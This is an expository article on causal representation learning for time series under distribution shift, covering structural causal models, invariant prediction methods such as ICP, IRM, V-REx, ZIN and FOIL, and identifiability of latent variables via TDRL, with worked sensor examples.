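# Causal representation learning for time series under distribution shift

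## Distribution shift and causal models in time series

Causal representation learning for time series is a branch of machine learning that tries to find the hidden variables behind recorded signals and work out which cause which. Its practical aim is to make predictions for places and periods that the training data did not cover. For instance, a model that labels sleep stages from brain recordings may do well on the machines in its training set but badly on a new one, because part of the pattern it fitted came from the machines rather than from sleep. Researchers call this kind of change in the data a distribution shift. The causal approach assumes that the relation between a cause and its effect should survive changes elsewhere in the system, while a mere correlation may not. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) set out the general programme in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*,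 and most of the vocabulary below follows theirs.

### Series, tasks and environments

A time series is a sequence of observations in time order, usually at equal intervals. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Time Series* (Wu, Teng and colleagues, 2025) writes a series as X_1, …, X_T, where each X_t is a list of p numbers, one for each measured quantity. A forecasting model takes a window of recent observations and predicts a later value, such as tomorrow's electricity demand. A window-classification model assigns a label, such as "walking", to a window. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising human activity from wearable sensors, uses windows of 200 time steps and starts a new one every 100 steps. A window from a six-channel recording is therefore a block of 6 × 200 numbers with one activity label. In both tasks, the value or label to be predicted is the target, Y, and anything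 a model reads or computes from the window is a feature.

An environment, which many papers call a "domain", is a source or period of data with its own distribution. Source environments can be different people, devices or hospitals. *BenchHAR* (2026), another activity-recognition benchmark, splits its data by person, by the sensor's position on the body, and by whether the device is an everyday one, such as a smartwatch, or a dedicated research instrument. *WOODS* (Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a watch that monitors vital signs, where a model can end up depending on differences in the size and hairiness of wearers' wrists.

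Period environments are stretches of a single series. The same watch records a lower heart rate at night, when most people sleep, so a model that relies on the time of day could raise a false alarm about someone who is working at night. The boundaries between periods are sometimes arbitrary. HAROOD, for example, sorts a recording's windows by time and cuts them into four equal parts. An electricity dataset in WOODS instead has 13 environments that correspond to months and holidays, which reflect real differences in demand. Many periods also recur, as December does every year, whereas a new wearer is an environment no model has seen. The aim with the electricity data is to do well in all of the periods, including the rare ones.

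Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation means good performance in an environment whose distribution differs from that of every training environment. It is hard to measure because people usually shuffle a dataset before splitting it into training and test sets. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) objects that shuffling destroys the record of how the data vary between sources, which is needed to tell stable patterns from unstable ones. Overlapping windows make the problem worse, because after a random shuffle half of a test window may already be in the training set.

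### Two kinds of shift

P(X) is the distribution of the inputs, and P(Y | X) is the distribution of the target given the inputs. Huang, Ma and Michailidis (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift*, define covariate shift as a change in P(X) but not P(Y | X), and concept shift as a change in P(Y | X) but not P(X). They classify seasonal fluctuations and sensor replacement as covariate shift, and regime changes and outside interventions as concept shift, but acknowledge that the two often can't be separated in practice. Wu and colleagues count any change in P(Y | X) as concept shift, whether or not P(X) changes. This broader definition is more practical because real changes seldom leave the inputs exactly the same.

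Under covariate shift, a model with exactly the right P(Y | X) stays right. At worst, test inputs fall where it had few training examples. Under concept shift, even a perfect model of the training data is wrong, and more data from the old environments will not fix it.

Sensor replacement does not quite fit the first category, though. If the new sensor reads twice as high as the old one, the same reading now corresponds to a different state of the world, so P(Y | reading) has changed too. Whether an event counts as covariate shift or concept shift depends on the choice of input variables. A causal model avoids this problem because it places the change in a particular part of the system.

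### Structural causal models over time

A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of equations, one for each variable, and each equation gives its variable as a function of that variable's direct causes and an independent noise term. Schölkopf and colleagues write it as

X_i := f_i(PA_i, U_i)

where PA_i stands for the "parents" of X_i, meaning its direct causes, and U_i is the noise. The sign := marks an assignment. The right-hand side produces the left, and nobody may rearrange the equation so that the effect produces the cause. The noise terms are independent of one another; if two of them moved together, something outside the model would be driving both, and the model would be missing a variable.

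In a time series, every variable has an equation at every time step. Belciug, Ferreira and Assaad (2025), in *On Efficient Adjustment for Micro Causal Effects in Summary Causal Graphs*, give a formal version in which a variable may depend on others at the same step or earlier, never later. Parents from earlier steps are lagged parents, and the rest are same-time parents. One of their illustrations is sleep and stress: how well a person sleeps affects stress on the following day, and stress affects the next night's sleep. With a single lag, and with each variable also depending on its own past, the equations are

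stress(t) := f( sleep(t−1), stress(t−1), noise )

sleep(t) := h( stress(t−1), sleep(t−1), noise )

This looks like a cycle only when the time indices are left out, since every arrow runs forward in time. Variables typically have parents at the same time step when sampling is slower than the process. For example, if someone recorded sleep and stress once a week, cause and effect would appear in the same row of data.

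Belciug and colleagues also assume that causal effects stay the same at every time step, which they call causal stationarity. They find this reasonable for a tightly controlled factory line, or for an intensive-care patient over a short, stable stretch. A mechanism that drifts over months violates this assumption. Period environments partly relax it by holding the equations constant within a period, while some of them may change from one period to the next.

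An intervention changes one or more of the equations. A hard intervention replaces an equation with a constant, as when a nurse sets the oxygen flow to a fixed rate. A soft intervention changes the function or the noise, as when a new sensor has a different gain. Schölkopf and colleagues propose treating environments as the results of interventions, whether or not anyone intended them, so winter or a firmware update can be an intervention.

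### When the target's mechanism stays fixed

A variable's mechanism is its own equation, or equivalently its distribution given its direct causes. The 2021 programme rests on the principle that mechanisms are independent modules: changing one does not change the others, and knowing one gives no information about the others. Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate this with imagined weather-station data from Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have different distributions of altitude, and so different joint distributions of altitude and temperature, but the physical process by which altitude affects temperature should be (nearly) the same in both. The reverse relationship, which predicts altitude from temperature, is not stable in this way. They also conjecture that small changes in a distribution usually come from changes in a few mechanisms, not all of them at once, and call this the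 sparse mechanism shift hypothesis.

If a shift changes other equations but not the target's, then P(Y | direct causes of Y) is the same in every environment, so a model that estimates this distribution correctly in one environment is also correct in the next. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, take a stronger result from earlier work. If the noise is additive and any shift that preserves the target's mechanism may occur, the predictor that uses only the direct causes has the smallest worst-case squared error of all predictors, including those that also use other features.

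That argument assumes that the shift spares Y's own equation. A drug that changes how the heart responds to exercise would break this for a model that predicts heart rate from exercise. More demanding is the assumption that the model sees every direct cause of Y, or at least that no unobserved cause varies between environments. Let C be the observed causes and H the unobserved ones. What a model can learn in environment e is, as Zuo and Wang show,

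P_e(Y | C) = ∫ P(Y | C, H) P_e(H | C) dH

The first factor inside the integral is the mechanism, which is the same in every environment. The second is the distribution of H given C, which can differ between environments, as the subscript e indicates. If it does, the left-hand side will generally differ too, and the predictor will fail even though the mechanism has not changed.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, think researchers can rarely claim to have included all the causes of a target. This is probably even harder in time series, because a cause whose lag is longer than the window lies outside the input, and a cause that appears and disappears between two recorded steps never enters the data. The training environments cannot confirm that every cause is included, because an omitted cause H may start to vary only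 in the new environment.

### Causes, effects and companions

The direct causes of Y appear on the right-hand side of Y's equation. In a time series, they often include Y's own recent past, since quantities such as traffic and air pollution tend to carry over from one day to the next.

An effect of Y has Y on the right-hand side of its equation. Effects can be very good predictors of their causes. For example, doctors usually diagnose an illness from its symptoms, which are effects of the illness.

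A variable can also precede and predict Y without either causing the other, because a hidden cause drives both. Butter and cheese prices both follow the price of milk, but cheese prices respond later because cheese takes longer to make, so past butter prices help forecast cheese prices. A tax on butter would make this forecast unreliable without changing the price of cheese.

A causal feature is a direct cause of the target Y, or represents one. A spurious feature is one whose association with Y can change between environments. Effects of Y and companions like the butter price are both spurious, because their association with Y depends on an equation other than Y's own. A spurious association is still real, and Machlanski and colleagues point out that it may stay stable across all the environments a study considers.

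### A worked example

The usual way to train a model does not use these distinctions. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the standard non-causal baseline, pools the data from all training environments and picks the model with the lowest average error on the pool, so the model can use any feature that lowers that error. On all ten WOODS datasets, ERM did worse out of distribution than in distribution. A small example shows why it picks up spurious features and how they can increase error.

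Suppose that Y is the acceleration of a person's arm, C is the muscular effort that causes it, and S is the reading of an accelerometer on the wrist in the same window:

Y = C + U

S = gY + V

Here C, U and V are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and g is the sensor's gain. Arjovsky and colleagues use the same chain of cause, target and effect. When the noise in their version has variance 1, their formulas give the weights below.

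A linear predictor has the form aC + bS. Since S = gC + gU + V, its error is

Y − aC − bS = (1 − a − bg)C + (1 − bg)U − bV

and, because the three terms are independent with variance 1, the expected squared error is

(1 − a − bg)² + (1 − bg)² + b²

In training, g = 1. Setting a = 1 − b removes the first term, and the remainder, (1 − b)² + b², is smallest at b = 1/2. So the best predictor is (C + S)/2, with an error of 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5. Without S, the best choice is a = 1, and the error is 1, which comes entirely from U. The reading halves the error because it contains U and the effort does not. With enough data, ERM over linear predictors will find (C + S)/2.

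A new wearer straps the device on upside down, so g = −1. With a = b = 1/2, the error is now 1² + (3/2)² + (1/2)² = 3.5. The predictor that uses C alone still has an error of 1, because g drops out of the formula when b = 0. The table also includes the best predictor that uses S alone, which has a lower error than the C-only predictor in training but the highest error of all after the shift.

| Predictor | Squared error, g = 1 | Squared error, g = −1 |
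|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 1 |
| 2S/3 | 0.67 | 6 |
| (C + S)/2 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

S is as informative about Y with its sign reversed as it was before. A model fitted in the new environment would be (C − S)/2, again with an error of 0.5. The old model does worse because it keeps the old sign on S. The example also supports the earlier criticism of the two kinds of shift, because which kind occurs depends on the variables the model uses. For a model that uses only C, nothing has shifted. For a model that uses only S, if all the variables are Gaussian, the inputs have the same distribution as before but their relation to Y has flipped, which is pure concept shift. For a model that uses both, the input distribution changes too, because the correlation between C and S has switched sign.

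How bad this looks depends on the criterion. Arjovsky and colleagues, like Schölkopf and colleagues, judge a predictor by its error in the worst possible environment. If g can take any value, every predictor with b ≠ 0 has unbounded error, and C is far better. But a reversed sign is a big change, and at g = 0.5 the two-feature predictor would still have the lower error, 0.875 against 1.

ERM can work here too. If half of the training windows had come from devices worn upside down, the average error on the pool would be (1 − a)² + 1 + 3b², and ERM would set b to zero on its own. In this example, ERM does poorly when a relation is largely the same across the training environments but breaks in the test environment.

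Machlanski and colleagues ran a similar simulation, in which the contribution of the non-causal features changes sign between training and test. They also found that the model with all features predicts better than the causal one when the sign holds, but worse when it flips. In their equation, however, the "non-causal" features feed into the target, so strictly speaking the flip changes the target's own mechanism. The example above changes S's equation instead and leaves the target's mechanism fixed, as the causal argument requires.

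The example favors C in that Y has no other cause except noise. Suppose Y also has a hidden cause H, so that Y = C + H + U. H has variance 1 in both environments, but its average is 0 in training and 2 in the new environment. The sensor is the right way up in both. The predictor C is now off by 2 on average in the new environment, and its mean squared error rises from 2 to 6. The best training predictor with both features becomes (C + 2S)/3, and its error rises only from 0.67 to 1.11, because S, the spurious feature, picks up most of the rise in H. Zuo and Wang use a closely related set-up to argue against relying on causes alone.

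### From channels to hidden variables

So far C and S have been separate columns, but they rarely are in recordings. In a photograph one can often cut the animal out from the background, but Gagnon-Audet and colleagues observe that in time series the stable features are often thoroughly mixed with the spurious ones. Schölkopf and colleagues describe the general situation as X = G(Z_1, …, Z_n), where the Z's are latent (unobserved) variables that help to generate the data, and G is the unknown mixing function that turns them into observations. Causal representation learning is the attempt to use X to recover the Z's and the SCM that connects them.

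One design in the 2021 paper has an encoder that maps an observation to noise terms, a set of structural equations that turn the noise into latent variables, and a decoder that maps the latent variables back to the observation. The model is trained to reproduce the observation. According to the paper, with independent samples from a single distribution, infinitely many sets of noise variables fit the data equally well. Narrowing these down requires more information, such as data from several environments or the order of events in time.

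Some researchers look for features whose relation to the target holds across environments, and treat those features as causes. Others first recover the latent variables, either from their behaviour over time or by training a model to tell matched pairs of segments from mismatched ones. They then select the causal variables, which in some versions may change over time. Opponents of both approaches argue that a model should use every predictive feature, including S, because a flip like the one in the example may be rare in practice and leaving S out reduces accuracy everywhere else.

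## Invariance across environments as the test of a causal feature

One way to find transferable features without using latent variables is to look for features whose relation to the target is stable across several environments. If mechanisms are fixed, direct causes keep a stable relation to the target, so features that show this stability are probably causal. Inferring causation from stability is weaker than inferring stability from causation, because spurious relations can be stable too.

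### Testing every set of features

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) introduced invariant causal prediction (ICP) in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, for data whose features are already separate columns. They assume that for some set of features the equation

Y = μ + (weighted sum of the features in the set) + noise

holds in every environment, with the same weights and the same noise distribution, and with noise independent of those features. The direct causes of Y form such a set, provided no environment changes Y's own equation.

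ICP tests whether each subset of the features, including the empty set, is invariant. The faster of its two versions fits a single regression to the pooled data and checks whether the residuals have the same mean and variance in every environment. If they differ significantly, ICP rejects the subset. It then returns the features that appear in all the subsets that were not rejected.

In the accelerometer example, where Y = C + U and S = gY + V, suppose two wearers have gains of 1 and 0.5, and the second works harder, so that the variance of C is 1 for the first and 4 for the second. The empty set fails the invariance test because Y varies more for the second wearer. S alone fails because its best weight is 0.67 for the first wearer and 1.11 for the second. C and S together also fail, because their weights are 0.5 and 0.5 for the first wearer but 0.8 and 0.4 for the second, so only C passes.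 If both people worked equally hard, however, Y would have the same distribution for both, the empty set would also pass, and the intersection of the passing sets would be empty.

This caution makes the guarantee possible. If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α, then with probability at least 1 − α the output contains no feature from outside the true set. This is because the true set passes its own test with that probability, and when it does, the intersection of the accepted sets can contain only features from the true set. The guarantee holds for any choice of environments. With only one environment, the empty set is invariant, so ICP identifies no causal features. The practical limits are the linear model and the number of sets to test, which exceeds a million at 20 features.

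Pfister, Bühlmann and Peters (2017) extended the method to ordered data without environment labels in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data*. They test whether a set of variables predicts Y with the same weights and the same Gaussian noise at every time step, by comparing regression coefficients and residual variances across many segments of the series. This avoids estimating the environments first by clustering or change-point detection and then running ordinary ICP, which can lose the guarantee. The method can also find same-time causes, which time order alone cannot identify, but only if the series is non-stationary, because the test needs changes to compare. If Y's own mechanism changes midway, they expect every set to fail the test and the method to return an empty set rather than wrong causes.

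### Penalties for learned representations

ICP does not help much when C and S are mixed together in a raw signal. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, searches over representations instead of sets. A representation Φ maps a window to features, and a predictor w maps the features to a forecast or label. With R_e as the average error in environment e, the ideal form is

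minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to: for every training environment e, no other predictor on top of Φ has a lower R_e than w.

Retraining the last layer on each environment separately would not improve predictions. For squared error, this means the average of Y given the features is the same in every environment. The noise around that average may differ between environments, which ICP does not allow.

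The constraint is expensive to check, because every candidate Φ needs a separate optimisation in each environment. The practical version, IRMv1, lets Φ output the prediction itself, multiplies it by a dummy number w fixed at 1, and penalises the slope of the error with respect to w:

Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (dR_e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

If scaling all the predictions up or down would reduce the error in some environment, the slope there is not zero and the loss rises. For instance, (C + S)/2 is the best predictor at a gain of 1, so its slope there is zero. At a gain of 0.5 (with C's variance back at 1), its predictions are slightly too small, and the slope is −0.25. The slope for C alone is zero at every gain.

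*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) proposes a simpler penalty, V-REx, on the variance of the errors themselves:

Σ_e R_e + β · Var(R_1, …, R_m)

At β = 0, V-REx is ERM, and a large β forces the errors to be equal, if necessary by making the model worse in the easiest environment. In a linear model whose causes are all observed and whose target is equally noisy everywhere, requiring exactly equal errors across three distinct interventions on each input forces the model to learn the causal weights. But V-REx penalizes differences in error whether they come from a poor fit or from unavoidable noise. If one wearer's movements are harder to predict, the penalty pushes the model to do worse on everyone else. IRM allows noise levels to differ between environments. V-REx has the advantage under pure covariate shift, where even a model that uses every input can meet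 the IRM constraint.

### Passing the test with the wrong features

With two environments, spurious features can satisfy either penalty. Suppose the training data come from wearers with gains of 1 and 0.5 who work equally hard.

| Predictor | Error, g = 1 | Error, g = 0.5 | Meets IRM constraint | Equal errors | Error, g = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 1 | yes | yes | 1 |
| 2S/3 | 0.67 | 1.33 | yes | no | 6 |
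| C + 2S/3 | 1 | 1 | no | yes | 3.67 |
| (C + S)/2 | 0.5 | 0.875 | no | no | 3.5 |

The best weight on S alone is 2g/(2g² + 1), which happens to be 2/3 at both gains. So 2S/3 satisfies even the ideal form of IRM, and because its total training error is the same as C's, the objective does not favor C. V-REx rejects 2S/3 but accepts C + 2S/3, which ties with C. With gains of 1 and 0.8, the predictor 0.77C + 0.68S has an error of 0.77 for both wearers, and V-REx ranks it above C.

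A third gain solves the problem here. For any predictor that uses S, the IRMv1 slope and the error are both quadratic in g, and a quadratic takes the same value at no more than two points, so only predictors that ignore S can pass at three different gains.

But adding environments does not always fix the gradient form. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) give a counterexample with binary variables in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* The causal feature agrees with the label 90% of the time. The spurious one agrees 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% in the test environment. The test loss is 0.18 for the ideal form of IRM, 0.28 for ERM, and 0.38 for the form with a linear w, which IRMv1 approximates. The linear form thus does worse than ERM, the method it was meant to improve on. They prove that this kind of failure can persist with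 infinitely many training environments. The linear form checks only whether rescaling the predictions would help, and for binary variables that is a much weaker test than checking every possible predictor.

### How many environments IRM needs

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) worked out how many training environments IRM needs to find the causal predictor in a simple classification model. Each example has a label, causal features whose relation to the label is fixed, and d_e environmental features whose average, given the label, changes between environments. The observation is a linear mixture of all these features. With E training environments and unlimited data in each, the best solution to the IRM problem is the causal predictor if and only if E > d_e.

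The failure below this threshold comes from counting equations. One looks for a weighted combination of environmental features whose best classifier weight is the same in all the training environments. That gives E equations in d_e unknowns, so when E ≤ d_e there is generally a solution. Adding this combination to the causal features keeps the constraint satisfied and lowers the training error, so IRM prefers it. Under some further conditions, a predictor that uses only environmental features beats the causal one as well. (The exact threshold depends on the model. The accelerometer example is a regression with one spurious feature, and it needs three environments.)

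By this count, the 13 environments in the WOODS electricity data would be enough for at most 12 environmental features, and the four periods in HAROOD would be enough for at most three. A network that reads windows of 1,200 numbers can easily compute more than 12 features that vary by person, device or season.

For non-linear mixing, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the causal features on inputs near the training data and all features on other inputs. Its IRM penalty shrinks exponentially with the dimension d_e, so it looks like a good solution when d_e is large. In a sufficiently different environment it behaves like ERM, and if the spurious correlations reverse there, its accuracy drops almost to zero. The IRM objective therefore fails to exclude such a predictor, though the result does not show that training would find it. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their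 results to V-REx and similar penalties.

Later variants mostly change the form of the penalty. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) modify the variance term in *Risk Variance Penalization* to give V-REx a firmer theoretical basis. Lai and Wang (2024) show in *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model* that the IRM penalty measures the total variation of the error as w changes, using squared slopes, and propose a version with absolute slopes. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) extends this work. These changes may well make training more stable. But a zero slope adds nothing to either the squared or the absolute penalty, so a predictor like 2S/3 would still go unpenalized, and the shortage of environments remains.

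### Learning invariance without environment labels

Most time series have no environment labels, and Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that pooled data can't replace them. In their example, a binary label Y agrees with feature X1 75% of the time and with feature X2 85% of the time. X1 may cause Y, with X2 an effect that agrees with Y 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. Or X2 may cause Y, with X1 an effect that agrees with Y 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. Pooling the two environments in equal parts gives the same distribution in both cases, so no algorithm can tell from the pooled data which feature is causal. They prove more generally that for pooled data with spurious features, another process generates the same data but has different invariant features.

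A method that succeeds anyway must rely on an extra assumption. Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) first trains an ordinary model, uses it to split the data into environments, and then applies invariant learning. This works if the ordinary model relies on the spurious feature. Lin and colleagues tested EIIL on images of coloured digits. When shape was the causal feature and colour the spurious one, its test accuracy was 67.2%. When they swapped the roles, it fell to 17.8%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. IRM with the true environment labels reached 66.4% in the first test and 84.7% in the second.

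Their own method, ZIN, needs an auxiliary variable, such as the time or place of each observation. One part of the model uses this variable to divide the data into environments, and chooses the division that makes the invariance penalty as large as possible. The other part learns features that keep the penalty small. In their theory ZIN finds the causal features under two conditions, both of which are also necessary:

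- Given the causal features, the auxiliary variable carries no further information about Y.
- For every spurious feature, some division based on the auxiliary variable makes its relation to Y change.

### Whether time order is enough

Time is a natural candidate for splitting a series into environments. Peters and colleagues show that the ICP guarantee still holds when the data are split by a variable that Y does not affect, and nothing in a series causes the date. In a simulation by Lin and colleagues, a spurious feature was 99.9% reliable in the first half of the series and 70% reliable in the second. With only the time index as its auxiliary variable, ZIN had a worst-case test accuracy of 85.4%, compared with 85.5% for IRM with the true environment labels and 57.3% for ERM.

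The simulation satisfies both conditions by design, but real series may not. The first condition fails if the target's mechanism drifts, or if a hidden cause follows the calendar. Flu outbreaks are more common in winter, for example, so the date helps predict cases even when the recorded causes are known. The second fails if the spurious relation never changes in the training data. Time order is a legitimate way to split the data, but it can't expose a relation that stays constant. If a manufacturer issues its first firmware update after the training data end, for example, no division of the earlier months will reveal the model's dependence on the old firmware.

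Lin and colleagues also used satellite time series to classify land cover, training on data from outside Africa and testing on data from Africa. Using location as the auxiliary variable gave 66.1% accuracy, against 58.3% for ERM. Using climate gave only 62.5%, which they attribute to a violation of the first condition, since climate itself helps predict what grows in a place. EIIL, which uses no auxiliary variable, reached 64.8%, so its assumption about the first model may have been roughly right here.

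### Inferring periods and hidden domains

Du, Wang and colleagues (2021) use time order directly in *AdaRNN*. They cut a series into ten equal parts and greedily choose boundaries between them to form two to ten periods that differ as much as possible. They train a recurrent network so that its internal features have similar distributions in all periods. They report an average accuracy gain of 2.6% on classification tasks and a 9.0% reduction in error on regression tasks over strong baselines.

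*AdaRNN* assumes that P(Y | X) never changes, so it addresses covariate shift but cannot detect a spurious feature. Matching distributions can also remove a causal feature. If a person exercises more in summer, the distribution of effort differs between seasons, and a representation with the same distribution all year would have to discard some information about effort. Arjovsky and colleagues make the same objection to distribution matching in general.

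DIVERSIFY, from *Out-of-Distribution Representation Learning for Time Series Classification* (2022), gives each window a provisional domain label. It alternates between choosing labels that make the domains as different as possible and learning features that differ as little as possible between them. These labels can capture differences that do not follow the calendar, such as styles of walking. But without an outside variable, the impossibility result applies, and a large difference between two groups of windows is not evidence that the feature behind it is spurious. An extended version, *DIVERSIFY* (2023), also detects out-of-distribution inputs.

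### FOIL: invariant learning for forecasting

Liu, Kamarthi and colleagues (2024) designed FOIL for forecasting, in *Time-Series Forecasting for Out-of-Distribution Generalization Using Invariant Learning*. They start from the problem that a window almost never contains all the causes of what happens next. If H stands for the hidden causes and Y_suf for the part of the target that the input determines, they assume

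Y = α(H) · Y_suf + β(H)

so that hidden causes can only stretch or shift the whole forecast period. A new flu strain might double every weekly count, for instance, but not change when the peak comes. Their surrogate loss removes both effects by rescaling the forecast and the actual outcome, each to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, before taking the squared difference. A forecast with the right shape but half the height has no surrogate loss.

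Training alternates between inferring environments and learning the representation. To infer environments, FOIL holds the representation fixed and repeats these steps:

1. Fit a separate output layer to the windows currently in each environment.
2. Move each window to the environment whose output layer gives it the lowest surrogate loss.
3. Replace each window's label with the most common label among its neighbours in time.

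It then updates the representation and a shared output layer to minimise

average_e(R_e) + λ₁ · R_ERM + λ₂ · Var_e(R_e)

where R_e is the surrogate loss in inferred environment e. The last term is the V-REx penalty. The middle term is ordinary error on the unscaled target, which the model needs because the surrogate loss ignores the forecast's level. The level is therefore the part of the forecast with the least protection against a shift in H.

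Adding FOIL to Informer, an older forecasting model, cut the average squared error by 76–85% on four datasets. Adding it to the stronger PatchTST cut the error by 10–31%. Liu and colleagues also compared the squared errors of different methods on Informer, using data on exchange rates, influenza-like illness (ILI) and two sets of electricity-transformer temperatures. IRM used equal stretches of time as its environments.

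| Method | Exchange | ILI | ETTh1 | ETTh2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.782 | 3.974 | 0.965 | 3.070 |
| IRM | 0.716 | 3.608 | 0.495 | 2.910 |
| EIIL | 0.540 | 3.251 | 0.673 | 1.252 |
| RevIN | 0.169 | 1.350 | 0.108 | 0.236 |
| FOIL | 0.136 | 1.047 | 0.088 | 0.210 |

RevIN standardises each input window and reverses the scaling on the forecast, without using environments or any notion of cause. Yet it accounts for about 90% of the improvement from ERM to FOIL on the illness data and 95% or more on the other three datasets. A few figures differ between the paper's tables, but not by enough to affect this. FOIL's advantage over the best competing method in each column is 9–13%, a useful gain but much smaller than the headline figures. When Liu and colleagues removed parts of FOIL one at a time, removing the surrogate loss worsened the forecasts most, which also suggests that handling changes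 of level and scale matters more here than finding invariant features.

The inferred environments look sensible on the illness data. With two environments, one consisted mostly of winter weeks and the other of summer weeks, and the 2009 H1N1 pandemic was grouped mainly with the winters. But step 2 sorts windows by how well each output layer predicts their outcomes, so the division depends on Y. Lin and colleagues warn against this because it can make even a causal feature look unstable. Step 3 moves the labels back towards a division by time. Without that step, FOIL did worse on all four datasets than it did with no environment inference.

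## Recovering latent causal variables from temporal structure

The invariance methods learn features and test their stability in a single step. A feature that fails the test could be entirely spurious, or it could blend a stable variable with an unstable one. Some researchers therefore want to recover the latent variables before picking out the causal ones. This is harder because the model must recover everything that shapes the signal, including variables unrelated to the target. But recovering the variables doesn't require target labels, so the model can learn from unlabelled recordings, which are usually far more plentiful.

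### Why unordered data are not enough

Suppose the channels of a wrist sensor depend on two independent latent variables, muscular effort (Z1) and the looseness of the strap (Z2), through an unknown but invertible mixing function g. Both are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define

A = (Z1 + Z2)/√2

B = (Z1 − Z2)/√2

A and B are also independent and Gaussian with variance 1. The channels are an invertible function of A and B, because Z1 and Z2 can be computed from A and B, and applying g to them then gives the channels. A model that has learned A and B therefore fits the data as well as one that has learned Z1 and Z2, however many windows it is trained on. But A and B each contain equal parts of effort and strap, so neither is a causal feature for a target that depends on effort.

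The problem remains when the latent variables are non-Gaussian. A suitable one-variable function turns any continuous variable into a Gaussian one, so one can transform Z1 and Z2 separately, rotate the results as above, and again get independent variables that mix the two. Linear methods can separate non-Gaussian sources because requiring g to be linear rules out the transforming step. Hyvärinen and Pajunen established this non-uniqueness in 1999, and every method below adds some assumption to avoid it.

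### How the past or a change of regime helps

Suppose the recordings come from two seasons. The looseness of the strap has variance 1 in both, but effort (Z1) has variance 1 in winter and 4 in summer. The covariance of A and B is half the difference between the two variances, so it is 0 in winter and 1.5 in summer. This rules out A and B if the latent variables must be independent in both seasons. Halving Z1 before blending would make the blends uncorrelated in summer, but their covariance in winter would then be −0.375. No rotation makes the blends uncorrelated in both seasons, because the ratio of the variances changes while the mixing function stays the same.

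Here the season is the auxiliary variable, but the past can also serve as one, without any labels. If effort varies more after a strenuous minute than after a quiet one, and looseness does not, the previous state replaces the season. Researchers call this kind of requirement sufficient variability. Ruling out every non-linear blend requires more variation than ruling out rotations, and the methods differ mainly in where that variation comes from.

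### TDRL: what the past alone can identify

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2022), in *Temporally Disentangled Representation Learning*, worked out when the past is enough. Their method, TDRL, assumes n latent variables that follow

x_t = g(z_t)

z_{k,t} = f_k( parents of z_{k,t} at step t−1, ε_{k,t} )

where x_t is the observation at time t, z_t is the list of latent variables, and ε_{k,t} is the transition noise. The functions f_k can have almost any smooth form, and longer lags work in the same way. The noise terms are independent of one another and over time, which excludes both same-time effects and hidden common causes.

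Because g is invertible, the observation at a single time step must determine all n latent variables. This is a strong requirement. An accelerometer reading, for example, does not determine speed. In *Towards Identifiability of Hierarchical Temporal Causal Representation Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2025) use three conditionally independent observations instead, pointing out that earlier methods cannot recover layered latent variables from single time steps.

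TDRL looks for an encoder that turns x_t into estimates ẑ_t without losing information, and whose components are independent of one another given ẑ_{t−1}, as the true ones are. To see when such an encoder must have found the true variables, write z_k for the current value of the kth latent variable, w_l for the previous value of the lth, and

η_k = log p(z_k | w)

for the log transition density. Each latent variable has two lists of derivatives, with one entry for every w_l:

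- ∂²η_k/∂z_k∂w_l, which measures how the past changes the slope of the log density
- ∂³η_k/∂z_k²∂w_l, which measures how the past changes its curvature

The condition is that these 2n lists are linearly independent as functions of w at every value of z_t. This means that a weighted sum of them can be zero for every possible past only if all the weights are zero.

The proof is short. Let a_ki = ∂z_k/∂ẑ_i be the rate at which the kth true variable changes with the ith learned one.

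1. The learned variables are independent given the past, so their joint log density is a sum of separate terms, and its cross derivative with respect to any two of them, ẑ_i and ẑ_j, is zero.
2. Written in terms of the true variables, the same log density is the sum of the η_k plus a term for how the change of variables stretches space.
3. The stretching term does not depend on the past, so differentiating the cross derivative by w_l removes it and leaves

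Σ_k [ ∂³η_k/∂z_k²∂w_l · a_ki a_kj + ∂²η_k/∂z_k∂w_l · ∂a_ki/∂ẑ_j ] = 0

4. The factors a_ki a_kj and ∂a_ki/∂ẑ_j do not depend on the past either, so they act as the weights in a weighted sum of the 2n lists. Linear independence forces them all to be zero.

So a_ki a_kj = 0 whenever i and j differ, which means each true variable depends on only one learned variable. The learned variables therefore match the true ones up to reordering and an invertible transformation of each. Effort could appear in any position, with its sign reversed or its scale changed nonlinearly, but the variable representing it would not depend on the strap. The lagged causal links can also be recovered, because these transformations don't change the conditional independences between variables.

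### Why fixed Gaussian noise breaks the condition

In a very common kind of time-series model, each variable is a function of the past plus Gaussian noise of fixed variance:

z_k = q_k(w) + ε_k

η_k = −(z_k − q_k(w))² / (2σ_k²) + constant

Differentiating η_k once by z_k gives −(z_k − q_k(w))/σ_k², and differentiating again gives −1/σ_k², which does not depend on the past, w. The third derivative, ∂³η_k/∂z_k²∂w_l, is therefore zero everywhere. A linearly independent set cannot contain a zero vector, so the condition fails. The term with a_ki a_kj in the equation at step 3 then vanishes, and nothing else prevents the learned variables from mixing.

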